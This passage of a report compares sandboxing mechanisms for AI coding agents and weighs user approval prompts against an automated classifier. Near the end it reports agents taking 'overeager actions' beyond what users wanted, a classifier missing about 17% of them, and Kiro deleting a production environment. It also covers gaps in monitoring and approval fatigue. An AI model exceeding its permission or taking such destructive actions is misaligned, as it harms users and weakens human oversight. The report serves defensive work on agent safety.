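| Mechanism | Start-up time | Slowdown | Memory | Which packages run |
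|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process evaluator | | | | Those the developer permits, in smolagents 1.26.0 |
| Runtime flags | | | | JavaScript packages within the permissions granted; compiled addons need a separate flag in Node.js 26 |
| Kernel rules | "Low-latency", according to Anthropic, 2026 | Under 3% with Hodor's filters, 2023 | | 168 of 169 in Hodor's tests, 2023 |
| gVisor | Shorter than for a microVM, according to Tan and colleagues, April 2026 | Higher cost per system call, same source | Lower resource costs than a microVM, same source | 86.91% of tasks passed, against 86.78% in ordinary containers, same source |
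| MicroVM | "Low hundreds of milliseconds" for Docker's cloud service, September 2026 | | Too much for Cursor's local agent, 2026 (virtual machines in general) | Ordinary Linux programs |
| WebAssembly | | | | Nearly all of the Python language with Pyodide |

Docker's start-up time is the company's own claim, repeated in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026). None of the slowdown figures is specific to file-heavy work. Installing packages and compiling code involve many small file operations, so a mechanism that slows each system call should slow these tasks the most.

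Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, and its engineers found that gVisor's slower system calls can make existing faults more likely to show. An Android email app's tests often failed under gVisor because two build steps ran at once, and one deleted a folder while the other was writing to it. The tests also failed in five of seven runs in ordinary containers. Running the two steps separately fixed the problem.

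Another problem came from a bug in how gVisor itself handled one system call. The bug made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Each agent's container ran tmux, so this wasted a lot of computing power until the engineers fixed the bug.

Some differences remain despite the near-equal pass rates. In one set of 89 terminal tasks, all passed in ordinary containers and 87 (97.75%) passed under gVisor. A company that runs many kinds of project can accept two failures, but they may be unacceptable to a developer whose one project is affected.

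Isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. Companies often install software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack, but it can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The cost of asking a person

A host program can instead set loose rules and ask the user to approve each risky action. This takes little extra computing but interrupts the user. NVIDIA's security testers warn that people who approve actions repeatedly may stop reading what they approve.

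In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure came from internal use, and Anthropic didn't say how many people or sessions it covered or what kinds of work they did. Its own developers may not be typical. Anthropic repeated the figure in 2026 without reporting a new measurement. The figure also doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

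The 2026 account also reports that users approved about 93% of prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to insert some harmful requests and see how often users approved them. Anthropic does say that users paid less attention as they saw more prompts, and that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them evidently switched from checking each step to watching for trouble.

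Either approach requires a user who understands the commands. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can usually tell what a shell command will delete. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval.

A second model can take over some of the approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. This trade-off could be good inside a sandbox that limits the damage, but a 17% miss rate is far too high for an agent with access to a production database. Anthropic says the classifier isn't a substitute for a sandbox.

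NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an action would break the sandbox's limits, because one approval shouldn't cover later actions. Users can tolerate this only if the limits fit the work well enough that exceptions are rare. Approval is probably most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo. After Kiro deleted the production environment, Amazon began requiring a second person to review any change an AI makes to production.
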